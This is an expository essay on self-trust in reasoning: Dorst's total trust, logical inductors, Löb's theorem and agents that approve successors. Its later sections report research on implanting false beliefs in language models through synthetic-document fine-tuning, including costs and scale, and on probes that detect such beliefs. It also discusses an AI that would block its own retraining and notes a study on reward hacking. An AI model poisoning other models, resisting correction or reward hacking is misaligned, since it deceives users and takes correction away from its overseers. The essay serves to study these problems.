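Dorst and colleagues think Reflection is too strict even as a test of genuine learning, because it excludes modest opinions. They keep the preference about decisions and drop the assumption that the later self knows her own credences. A decision is a finite list of options, each with a payoff in every world. A strategy chooses an option based on the expert's credences, and the expert recommends a strategy if it always picks an option that the expert rates at least as high as any other. You value the expert if, for every decision, you expect any strategy it recommends to do at least as well as any single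 option.

Nora values her later self, whom listening helps. A bettor can still profit from her change of mind if he can trade at her later prices. Today he buys 0.3 of a ticket on a leak from her for 15 cents, and tomorrow he sells her a whole ticket. If the pipe leaks, he receives 90 cents for the whole ticket and 30 cents from the part he bought, and he pays her a dollar. If the pipe is sound, he receives 20 cents for the whole ticket and pays her nothing. After subtracting the 15 cents he spent today, he gains 5 cents in either case.

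Dorst and colleagues reply that Nora isn't facing a single decision, because the price she pays depends on what she believes. They prove that when the payoffs are fixed in advance and she can always refuse to bet, some pair of decisions guarantees her a loss if and only if she fails to value her later self. They are inclined to discount Dutch books with varying prices but say the matter needs more discussion. Discounting such books seems wrong for a reasoner who posts her credences as prices, although she could correct herself by reading her own price.

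### Estimates above a threshold

It would be useful to state what valuing an expert requires of a person's beliefs, without running through every decision. Dorst, in *Evidence*, starts from the fact that learning an expert's exact credence can be bad news. If Nora learns that her later credence in a leak is exactly 0.2, she learns that it isn't 0.9. Learning that it is at least some number can't be bad news in this way, as long as her later credences tend to go with the truth. If "at least t" lowered her confidence in A, "below t" would have to raise it, and her later credence would point the wrong way. He therefore proposes the condition

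Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

Nora satisfies the principle when listening helps her but not when listening misleads her, because in the latter case, given a later credence of at least 0.8, she is certain that the pipe is sound.

Dorst proved that valuing an expert entails this condition, together with a version that adds further suppositions. He conjectured that the stronger version was also enough to guarantee valuing, but Husic and Fitelson, two of his later co-authors, found a counterexample with three worlds. The trouble is that both versions deal only with the probabilities of propositions, while a decision can have many different payoffs. Dorst and colleagues therefore extend the condition to estimates of quantities. You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity X and threshold t for which the condition has positive probability,

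E₀(X | E₁(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

where E₁ is the expert's estimate. Applying this to −X gives the matching condition for estimates of at most t.

Suppose a damp patch in Nora's cellar comes from a leaking pipe, groundwater or condensation, and that she gives each a credence of 1/3. Tomorrow she may face a bet that wins $5 if the cause is the pipe, loses $1 if it is groundwater, and loses $10 if it is condensation. Her later credences depend on the true cause:

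| True cause | Pipe | Groundwater | Condensation | Later estimate of the bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipe | 8/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 | −25 cents |
| Groundwater | 6/16 | 8/16 | 2/16 | +12.5 cents |
| Condensation | 4/16 | 4/16 | 8/16 | −$4 |

Her credence in the true cause always rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and she satisfies Dorst's threshold condition for every proposition about the cause, but total trust fails. She will accept the bet only if the cause is groundwater, in which case she will lose a dollar. So her estimate today of the bet's value, given that her later estimate is at least zero, is −$1.

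Changing the middle row to 5/16, 8/16 and 3/16 is enough to restore it. Her later estimate of the bet is then −81 cents if the cause is groundwater, and she always refuses the bet. Dorst and colleagues prove a general test that covers all other quantities too. The test requires each row to be a weighted average of the other rows the expert considers possible and the credences the expert would have if it learned that this row was its own. The person's present credences must also be an average of the rows.

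Learning that the middle row was hers would make Nora certain of groundwater. The new middle row is a weighted average of that certainty (1/3), the pipe row (7/12) and the condensation row (1/12). For the original middle row, the weights would have to be 1/3, 5/6 and −1/6, and an average can't have a negative weight. After the change, the other rows and Nora's present credences also pass.

### Better decisions and better estimates

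Dorst and colleagues' main theorem is that, with finitely many worlds, a person totally trusts an expert exactly when she values it.

The argument for one direction generalises the damp patch example. If total trust fails for X at threshold t, suppose the expert must choose between X and a fixed sum slightly below t. If the sum is close enough to t, the expert chooses X exactly when its estimate of X is at least t. But given that the expert chooses X, the person expects X to be worth less than the fixed sum, so she would rather take the sum.

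For the other direction, suppose that Nora totally trusts her later self but would still rather take some option now than follow the recommended strategy. She then expects that option to beat the strategy, so in some world her later self must expect this too. Let t be the largest amount by which her later self expects any option to beat the strategy, in any world Nora considers possible. Wherever her later self expects the option with this largest margin to win by t, it is her later self's favourite, so (leaving ties aside) the strategy already chooses it and the actual margin is zero. Given a later estimate of at least t, Nora's estimate of the margin today is therefore zero, which contradicts total trust. Ties need a longer argument.

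Their theorem about accuracy applies to one quantity at a time. A person totally trusts an expert's estimate of a quantity exactly when she expects it to be more accurate than her own by every suitable measure of accuracy. A measure is suitable if each coherent person expects her own estimate to be more accurate by that measure than any other fixed number. The only exception is when the person is sure that her estimate equals the expert's, because neither is then more accurate.

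The words "every measure" in the theorem matter because expecting better accuracy on one measure isn't enough for total trust. Suppose Nora has credence 0.2 that her roof needs replacing, and tomorrow she will have credence 1 if it does and 0.4 if it doesn't. She expects her squared error to fall from 0.16 to 0.128. But tomorrow she will certainly be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the roof needs replacing, and she now values that ticket at 20 cents, so she doesn't totally trust her later credence. The earlier accuracy result for logical inductors used only squared error, so on its own it wouldn't establish total trust.

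Total trust on one question can also hold where Reflection fails, even if the expert knows its own credences. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert with four equally likely states, whom we can suppose is a weather forecaster. In one state she is certain of rain, in another she is certain of dry weather, and she is right in both. In the other two her credence in rain is 0.6, and it rains in one of them. Given a forecast of exactly 0.6, the chance of rain is 0.5, so Reflection fails. But the chance is 2/3 given a forecast of at least 0.6, and 1/3 given a forecast of at most 0.6, so you can leave bets on the weather to her.

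If the forecaster were your later self, van Fraassen's bettor could still make 5 cents on a dollar ticket, because his bets also depend on what you will believe. Persi's listener is worse off, because she doesn't totally trust her later self even about the coin. Her later self is overconfident at a credence of 1, and no higher credence can offset this.

### Total trust and the inductor's Self-Trust

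Total trust and the Self-Trust theorem for logical inductors have the same form: today's estimate, conditional on the later estimate being above t, is at least t. Total trust is exact and covers every quantity defined on a finite set of worlds. Self-Trust holds approximately, in the limit, for efficiently computable sequences of sentences, and it needs a smoothed threshold. The theorem with weights extends Self-Trust to sequences of quantities between 0 and 1, since the weight can depend on whether the later estimate is above t.

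Total trust follows from preferring the expert's decisions or expecting its estimates to be more accurate, and a person can be coherent without doing either. A logical inductor, by contrast, must learn to trust its own later prices, because otherwise a bounded trader could exploit it.

In some ways a logical inductor trusts itself more than total trust requires. It approximately satisfies the average claim, which Nora violates when she listens to the pipe. It also approximately agrees with its later price within a narrow band, where the weather forecaster fails. And it learns what its own prices are, so it can't keep confusing 0.9 with 0.2, as Nora does.

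Dorst and colleagues' theorems assume coherent credences, which a logical inductor need not have on any given day. The possible worlds in these theorems also can't represent doubt about a digit of pi. So without further argument, Self-Trust doesn't show that a logical inductor would always prefer to let its later self decide.

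## Trusting a successor that reasons better

A reasoner can also leave decisions to something other than its later self. A program might rewrite its own code, or build a new program that thinks faster and knows more, and it would have to judge beforehand whether this successor will act well. It can't work out each of the successor's choices in advance, because if it could, it would already reason as well as the successor, just as someone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion.

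In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take from this the Vingean principle that an account of trust must work for a trustor who can't predict what the trustee will do. The trust therefore has to rest on general properties of the trustee, such as the evidence it requires before it acts. They credit the principle to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. In a 2015 report, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

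### Why an agent can't prove its successor right

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proofs. Suppose such an agent wants a bridge to stand for 50 years, and it takes an action only once it has proved, from a set of axioms T, that the action will keep the bridge standing. It could build a successor with the same goal, the same rule and the same axioms, but a much faster search for proofs. By its own rule, it must first prove that whatever the successor does will keep the bridge standing. The obvious argument is:

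1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action will keep the bridge standing.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So any action the successor takes will keep the bridge standing.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's program, but it can't prove the second. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that, for any T strong enough to describe computations and any sentence φ,

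if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

Let φ be "blowing up the bridge will keep it standing". To rule out a mistake by the successor, the agent needs to prove that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if T proves φ. The same goes for every other action. If the agent could complete the argument for all actions at once, T would prove that every action keeps the bridge standing, including blowing it up. The agent could have approved an action without a successor if that action is the only one for which it can complete the argument.

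Löb's proof relies on a sentence about its own provability. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and let ψ be a sentence that T can prove equivalent to "if □ψ, then φ". Now assume that T proves "if □φ, then φ". T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose □ψ.
2. Because ψ is equivalent to "if □ψ, then φ", T proves that conditional too.
3. When T proves something, it also proves that it does, so T proves □ψ.
4. From the last two steps, T proves φ, which is to say □φ.
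5. By the assumption, φ.

This shows that if □ψ, then φ. That implication is ψ, so T has proved ψ. T can verify this proof, so it also proves □ψ, and φ follows.

If φ is "0 = 1", the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ" amounts to the claim that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that claim only if it proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

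The proof uses only a few properties of "T proves", and some standard accounts of knowledge and belief give the same properties to "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these accounts become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences like ψ. The usual logics of knowledge, for example, assume that whatever an agent knows is true. By Löb's argument, the agent would then know everything, including contradictions. The usual logic of belief makes the weaker assumption that the agent never believes a contradiction, which is still enough to make the logic inconsistent. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

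### Partial escapes

An agent can approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms than its own. Let T₁ be T together with the principle that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can then approve a successor that uses T. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that each agent in a line of successors must use a weaker theory than its maker, even if it searches for proofs faster. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can start a line of 100 successors approved in this way, but the last one uses T and can't approve another like itself.

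*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two other ways to avoid the problem. One is to let the second agent prove theorems for the first but not act. The first agent then needs to trust only the second's verdict that an action is permissible. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean barring changes to parts of its code. The other is to add a predicate to the logic, meaning roughly that a sentence is rightly assertible, so that the first agent can reason about what its successor may assert instead of what is true. The agent must then accept assertibility as good enough. If the logic also had a rule that every assertible sentence is true, Löb's argument would apply again.

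A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on these problems, suggested keeping the top level of a learning algorithm fixed while everything below it becomes more capable. The system would never have to approve a replacement for the part that approves changes, but it couldn't improve that part either.

Complete trust would also lead to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed eventually. It builds a successor with the same goal and leaves the pressing to that successor. If every successor does the same, no agent ever presses the button, even though each one approved the next.

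Löb's theorem is about proof, and an agent might do better with probabilities. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong didn't show, however, that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests something similar for estimators that rely on heuristic arguments. If such an estimator learns that there is a good argument that a number is large, it could raise its estimate without being given the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, since a later argument can always overturn the estimate.

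### Trust in stronger theories

A logical inductor gets around the obstacle by assigning high probabilities to limited claims. Let Γ be the consistent axioms that its deductive process works from, such as those of Peano arithmetic, and let f be any computable function. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Pₙ("no proof of a contradiction from Γ has f(n) or fewer symbols") ≈ 1

The function can grow so fast that nobody could search through all the proofs in question. Each claim is still a theorem, because a program that did search them would find no contradiction, and each takes little time to write down. If the inductor kept pricing these claims at 90 cents, a trader could buy them and gain 10 cents each time the deductive process completed a search.

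The result also holds for other consistent theories whose axioms a program can list, including theories stronger than Γ. If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, an inductor that starts from Peano arithmetic learns to trust that no ZFC proof of at most f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction. The inductor thus comes to trust a theory stronger than its own, since ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, whereas the proof-based agents could approve only weaker theories.

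A reasoner could match this result by assuming that every theory is consistent, but it would then trust an inconsistent theory until someone found the contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can quickly write out a list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to recognise the nth as inconsistent by day n, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is very long.

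None of this conflicts with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The inductor becomes nearly certain that no proof in Γ up to a given length derives a contradiction, but not that Γ is consistent, which would rule out such proofs at any length. Γ can prove neither its own consistency nor the negation, so the price of the consistency claim converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1.

A consistent theory can also prove falsehoods. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains so after adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", because otherwise Peano arithmetic would prove its own consistency. The inductor therefore learns to trust the resulting theory not to contradict itself, even though one of its axioms is false.

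The inductor can still safely trust some of a successor's conclusions. Suppose a successor uses ZFC to prove that the program controlling a bridge's dampers won't fail in its first billion steps. If the program did fail, a record of its run would yield a proof of the failure, which would contradict the successor's proof. As long as the combined length of the two proofs is below f(n), the inductor has good reason to believe the successor. This works for any claim that a finite computation could refute, such as a program never failing, but not for the claim that a program will eventually stop. A consistent theory can prove that a program stops when it actually runs forever, and no finite run would expose the error.

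Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish trusting a theory from trusting oneself. The self-trust theorems are about trusting oneself, and they satisfy the Vingean principle because they cover later prices that the inductor can't yet compute.

### A successor with its own prices

The trade behind those theorems relies on three facts about the later self. The inductor has access to the program that will produce the later estimate, so it can price a contract on that estimate. The same market sets the later price of X and the later estimate, so the two contracts in the trade reach the same price. Traders also know the day on which the two prices will match.

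A successor with a different design might satisfy the first condition, since the inductor could have the successor's source code. But the second condition fails. Suppose a contract on X costs 40 cents today and a contract on the successor's later estimate of X costs 55. On day m the successor estimates X at 70 cents, but the inductor, still running, prices the contract on X at only 45.

| Trade | Trader's cash |
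| --- | --- |
| Buys the X contract today | −40 cents |
| Sells the contract on the successor's estimate today | +55 cents |
| Sells the X contract on day m | +45 cents |
| Buys back the contract on the successor's estimate on day m | −70 cents |
| Total | −10 cents |

If the contract had been on the inductor's own later estimate, the same trade would have gained 15 cents. Here the trader loses money because the inductor's estimate has not moved to match the successor's. The 15-cent difference between today's two prices may just mean that the inductor predicts that the successor will overestimate X, as Nora thinks her roofer does.

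The timing of a successor's report can also be a problem. A deferral function calculates the later day, but a successor might report only when it has finished thinking. A trader who doesn't know when that will be can't be sure of closing one position in time to open the next.

Even a successor that is also a logical inductor needn't agree with its predecessor. If Γ neither proves nor disproves a sentence, the criterion requires only that the sentence's price not converge to zero or a dollar. One inductor's price could converge to 30 cents and another's to 70 cents. Each could predict the other's price accurately, and it could still be that no bounded trader can exploit either of them.

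An inductor can still learn from the successor's record. Suppose the successor often estimates the probability of a sentence at about 0.9, and the deductive process soon settles these sentences. If 90 percent of them are true, the inductor must learn to price such sentences at about 90 cents given an estimate of about 0.9, because otherwise a trader could bet on the difference. If only 60 percent are true, it must learn to price them at about 60 cents. Unlike the inductor's trust in its later self, this trust depends on the successor's past accuracy.

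Such a record covers only questions that someone eventually settles, and the successor may do worse on the rest. It might answer carefully while its answers can be checked and carelessly afterwards. In *Abram Demski*, an outline of the research he supervises in the MATS training programme, Demski notes that intelligent agents can undo otherwise robust empirical patterns, which makes it harder to generalise from observing such agents. In another MATS outline, he says it is an open question when one learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another.

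### Trust as not wanting to interfere

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. Whether it trusts the other therefore depends on which modifications are available. The definition applies to an agent and its later self, a person and the AI system they build, or an AI system and the people in charge of it, whom it could manipulate. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time.

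Many agents fail this test even when they expect to reason well. Suppose Omega, who can predict you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, you expect to gain $45 by being someone who pays. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that makes its decision then will refuse. Such an agent would therefore modify itself before the toss so that it had to pay, even though it has no doubt that it will see the coin correctly.

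Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict by having the agent choose the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at the start, with one action for every situation the agent might face. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is fair, meaning that the agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it came to do it. In a fair world, any policy that includes self-modification is only as good as another policy that produces the same outward behaviour without it.

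They don't find this result very satisfying. A single calculation has already settled every later choice, so no later self does any reasoning that the earlier one has to trust.

In the original version, UDT 1.0, an agent chooses one action at a time and can be uncertain about its other choices. This makes it a better model of trust, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you press a green or red button twice. You always know which press you are making, but during the second you can't remember which color you pressed first. You get $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red, and otherwise nothing. If you think there is a chance p that your other press is red, pressing red is worth 5p dollars on average and pressing green is worth 10(1 − p). If p is above 2/3, you press red, although pressing green both times would have earned more.

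Demski and colleagues therefore rule out such problems by assuming that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action that policy takes must look at least as good to the agent as the action the agent would actually take. With this assumption and fairness, they prove that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they call the new assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

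Their third theorem gives the agent more to reason about. It allows only modifications that fix a single choice elsewhere, and its argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Modifying yourself is worth as much as pretending to do so and then making the choice that the modification would have forced.
2. That can't be worth more than the best available pair of actions, one for now and one for the other choice.
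3. You expect the action picked out by calculating the best pair to be worth at least as much as the best pair you can name today.
4. You expect your other self, who considers only its own choice, to pick that same action.
5. So not modifying yourself is at least as good.

The agent needs to know only the rule by which its other self will choose, not what it will do. But Demski and colleagues think the third step is too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The step also excludes reasonable self-doubt. Someone who expects a salesman to talk her into a bad choice doesn't expect that choice to be as good as the best one she can name today, and she might be wise to restrict her later options.

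*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript, weakens this step. If the agent undervalues its other choice by at most ε, it prefers a modification by at most ε too. The manuscript then uses the bounded agents of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer to argue that a learning agent's average error shrinks to zero. The argument requires either restrictions on how the agent's choices depend on each other or a commitment to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. The agent can learn what a modification is worth by pretending to make it and then making the choice it would have forced. Demski and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn this way about a modification that changed it permanently in infinitely many situations, because it would never finish observing the consequences.

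The manuscript still assumes that predecessor and successor share one set of prices. It leaves open the case where the successor runs its own logical inductor, which would create a second price system. Demski's later paper, *Communication & Trust*, changes a different assumption. He explains in *Understanding Trust project update* that the earlier paper treated self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work, while the new one gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls it an incremental improvement.

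### Stipulating exact Reflection

An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues hope to find extra conditions that would let an agent of this kind behave sensibly despite a bad start. One ingredient is an unpublished construction of Sam Eisenstat's, Bayesian Logical Induction, which treats the inductor's whole list of prices on a later day as a single observation. If Q is a possible list of prices for day m, the construction sets

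Pₙ(φ | the price list on day m is Q) = the price of φ in Q

This is Reflection for the whole belief state at once, and it holds exactly every day. The average claim for the next day's prices also holds exactly, apart from rounding. A description of a whole price list is too long to trade in that day's market, so the construction can set these conditional probabilities without making the inductor exploitable.

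But Reflection here is assumed rather than learned by the inductor. Demski and colleagues point out that the requirements allow the reasoner to assign probability zero to any change between today's prices and tomorrow's. A reasoner can therefore satisfy Reflection exactly and still have foolish expectations about its future beliefs. Like Reflection, the rule also gives the wrong answers for sentences that refer to their own later prices.

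### Beliefs and aims

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an agent whose successor has the same goal. Löb's theorem still prevents the agent from approving the successor, because the agent can't vouch for what the successor will believe. A successor can also have accurate beliefs but the wrong aims. Suppose a surveyor knows exactly what is wrong with Nora's roof but earns a commission on replacements. If a $2,000 repair would work as well as a $12,000 replacement, Nora should adopt his private opinion about the roof, but she shouldn't let him place the order.

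The theorems about logical inductors concern only beliefs, since a logical inductor doesn't make decisions. Total trust goes further because it implies a willingness to let the expert's credences guide one's choices, but the payoffs in those choices are still one's own. Total trust in the surveyor's opinion would be enough if he recommended whatever he estimated was best for Nora, but not if he recommended what was best for himself. Demski and colleagues' definition covers faults in both beliefs and goals, because an agent would have reason to modify a successor that had either.

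Nora also knows the surveyor's opinion only through what he tells her, and he may exaggerate for the sake of his commission. If a successor's aims affect its reports, its predecessor can't rely on its beliefs without knowing something about those aims.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio tries to separate the two with his proposed "Scientist AI". *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* recounts that he wants to train systems that predict without pursuing goals, much as the laws of physics yield predictions without favouring any outcome. Their training data would distinguish verified facts from claims that people have made. Bengio argues that people could trust such a system not to lie when it expresses high confidence, although he doesn't claim to have fully solved the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

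If this worked, it would remove one reason to distrust a successor's reports, but the successor could still be honest but overconfident. A surveyor who earns no commission may feel 95 percent sure of his judgments about a certain kind of roof and be right only 60 percent of the time. Nora would need his record on roofs that someone later opened up to find that out.

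## Beliefs expected to change through training or tampering

An AI system's developers, and anyone else who gains access to it, can change its beliefs by training it further, whereas a roofer or a surveyor can change Nora's opinion only by talking to her. A system that expects such a change must decide beforehand how far to trust the belief it will end up with.

### Learning, correction and corruption

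A person's belief may change because she has learned something, such as the result of a pressure test, or because she has corrected a fault in her thinking, such as a habit of ignoring one kind of evidence. Something may also have corrupted her belief, as the drug LSQ does. Any of these could leave her with a credence of 0.9, so one cannot tell from the later credence which of them happened.

In an example from Briggs, you are agnostic about God and are thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief. You expect that studying there could leave you 90 percent confident that God exists. You might think the university would ruin your standards of evidence. You might instead think you are bad at gathering evidence about God, and that the university would attune you to a more sentimental kind. Or you might expect it to do some of each,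 by showing you real evidence and teaching you to overrate it.

Briggs says you should obey Reflection if you think the university would only help you gather evidence. But a correction can also change how you weigh evidence you already have. Briggs's adjustment for expected errors, D, measures your later credence against your present standards, so it counts the repair of a bad standard as an error, just as it counts damage to a good one.

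### A medical system that may be retrained

Suppose an AI system that advises doctors has a credence of 0.2 that a new drug is safe, and this is the right credence given its evidence. There is a 0.3 chance that the drug's maker will gain access to the system and train it to have a credence of 0.9, whether or not the drug is safe. Otherwise the system will read the results of an honest trial, which have a 0.1 chance of raising its credence to 0.9 and a 0.9 chance of lowering it to about 0.12.

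| How the later credence arises | Later credence | Probability | Probability that this happens and the drug is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The maker trains the system | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| Favourable trial | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.063 |
| Unfavourable trial | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.077 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.200 |

The system has a 0.37 chance of ending up at 0.9. Its present credence that the drug is safe, given that it does, is therefore

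(0.060 + 0.063) / 0.37 ≈ 0.33

where Reflection requires 0.9. Its expected later credence is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41, so it violates the average claim as well. Van Fraassen's three bets win

0.37 × (0.9 − 0.33) ≈ 0.21

or 21 cents for certain on each dollar ticket.

The system can't avoid this loss by changing its belief now. To satisfy Reflection without changing its forecast of its later belief, it would have to raise its present credence to 0.41, and it would then pay 41 cents today for tickets worth 20 cents on its evidence. Its owners could prevent the loss by keeping the drug's maker out, or by stopping the system from betting after any training. So an agent whose present belief is right can still be exploitable across a change of belief.

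The self-trust theorems for logical inductors don't apply here, because they assume that present and later prices come from a single process that no bounded trader can exploit. Overwriting the prices from outside breaks that assumption. The inductor's contracts on its later prices pay according to what its program would output, so it could price them perfectly even while the machine displays a number an intruder typed in.

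The overwriting could instead be part of the program. The logical induction criterion can still be met if this happens on only finitely many days. But if it happens to one sentence after another forever, and a bounded trader can tell which sentences are at risk, the trader can exploit the reasoner by buying tickets at 20 cents and selling them for 41 cents on average.

### When the present belief is the damaged one

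Now suppose that the maker of a rival drug had already tampered with the system. The evidence supported a credence of 0.9, but the rival trained the system down to 0.2 and left no trace. There is a 0.3 chance that the developers will find out and restore the 0.9. If the system describes its prospects as before, it treats the repair as corruption, and all its calculations come out the same, including the 21-cent loss.

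The system's distrust then keeps the error in place. It judges the retraining by its damaged credence, so it would expect to do better by blocking the retraining if it could. A rule of always accepting retraining would solve this problem, but it would also make the system accept tampering by the drug's maker.

The system needs to know whether the training depends on the truth. Suppose whoever controls the training would set the system's credence that the drug is safe to 0.9 with probability 0.8 if the drug is safe and 0.175 if it isn't. The overall chance of training is still 0.3, but the system's credence that the drug is safe, given that the training happens, is now 0.16/0.30, or about 0.53, up from 0.2 when the training didn't depend on the truth.

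Evidence of interference is also useful. In the original case, suppose an auditor's test flags 80 percent of beliefs that someone has written in and 10 percent of honest ones. Given a later credence of 0.9, the present credence that the drug is safe should be 0.22 if the test flags the later credence and 0.56 if it doesn't. But even a perfect test for interference would also flag the developers' repair, so the auditor would still have to find out who trained the system and what they knew.

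A record of past answers is harder to fake. The developers can keep a copy of the system from before training, ask both versions the same questions, and compare their accuracy once the correct answers are known. This would reveal a general decline in judgment, though it might miss a change to a single belief.

### Implanting beliefs in language models

Researchers have given language models false beliefs, partly to see how a model behaves when it believes that nobody is testing it. They mostly use synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a second model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted. The researchers then train the first model further on these documents.

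Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false claims, ranging from invented recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. They implanted each claim separately in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents cost about $80 per claim to generate, and the belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 of them. By "belief" they mean that the model's answers and internal activity fit the claim, which is not the same as a betting price.

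The implanted beliefs also affected answers to related questions. Slocum and colleagues taught one model that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F, and then asked it to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. In tests like this, models generally reasoned from the false claim. Stating the claim in the prompt worked about as well in these tests, but models often gave up a prompted belief when another model argued against it, whereas beliefs from document training mostly survived four rounds of argument.

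One of their tests comes close to asking a model to distrust itself. They told the model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly in the models trained on documents. Longer reasoning also had little effect. In Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before answering, 10 percent or less of the reasoning changed position partway through.

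Forewarning the model did little to stop it from adopting the false claims. Before implanting them, the researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a published description of the technique, but the implanting worked just as well. They also labelled every document as synthetic text meant to make a model believe something false. The labels weakened only the most absurd beliefs, even though the model easily recognised the labelled documents as false when asked. Van Fraassen thought that a forewarned scientist should guard against changing his mind for bad reasons, but training changed these models' beliefs even though they could recognise a bad reason when asked.

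The implanted beliefs also came with invented support. A model trained to believe that traders unconsciously follow Fibonacci ratios planned a trading program around a 2018 study by a researcher who doesn't exist. This resembles Briggs's version of the drug case in which you come to believe that God has told you you can fly. Asking the later self for its reasons wouldn't expose the corruption, because the reasons are corrupted too.

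The method has limits. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. False claims took hold more fully when the original model had considered them more probable, and this factor explained roughly 60 percent of the variation between claims on most measures. Larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, but the most capable models in the study were from the GPT-4.1 series, which is far behind today's best.

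Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim, and then tested it on new claims. They counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims. The model also abandoned these beliefs more easily under pressure than beliefs from separate document training.

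Whoever writes the prompt can choose what such a model later believes. If the model's only information is that someone will insert a claim, chosen independently of whether it is true, then the model's later belief in that claim is no evidence that the claim is true.

An implanted belief doesn't always have the effects one would expect of a real one. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the intended task) as compatible with good behaviour. This belief was meant to let the model learn to reward hack without becoming misaligned more broadly, but the documents didn't prevent the broader misalignment.

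Training on synthetic documents can also be used to correct a model, so a model that resisted all such training would resist being corrected this way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the specification for their behavior. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had described.

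### Detecting a change that has already happened

Researchers can look for an implanted belief inside the model. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell ordinary true statements from false ones. The probes mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to separate the false claims from the true ones. These probes caught most of the false claims but missed every invented event set after the model's original training data ended and three of the five set before then.

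Even a successful probe may not have detected disbelief. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up on the wording of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did. Sutradhar and Roger instead looked for words like "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal activity as it answered. The original model showed clear signs of rejecting a false claim in its prompt, but the trained model didn't.

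A model can also retain an old belief after an edit gives it a new one. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports recovering the earlier answer for about 80 percent of edited facts by adding a learned signal to the prompt, without undoing the edit. The edits changed the model's parameters directly, which Slocum and colleagues found produces shallower beliefs than document training, so the figure may not hold for beliefs instilled by document training. The recovered answer may also be wrong, because developers use such edits to replace outdated facts.

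Models are much worse at reporting changes on their own. When Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been trained on something false and asked what it was, some named the implanted claim. But they named it about as often when told that the information was true. The training apparently made the topic come to mind more readily without making the models suspect that the claim was false. Mixing web pages into the training data and putting a fixed tag before each document almost eliminated even this ability. Asking whether the model had any surprising beliefs often worked better, though probably only because the documents had a surprised tone.

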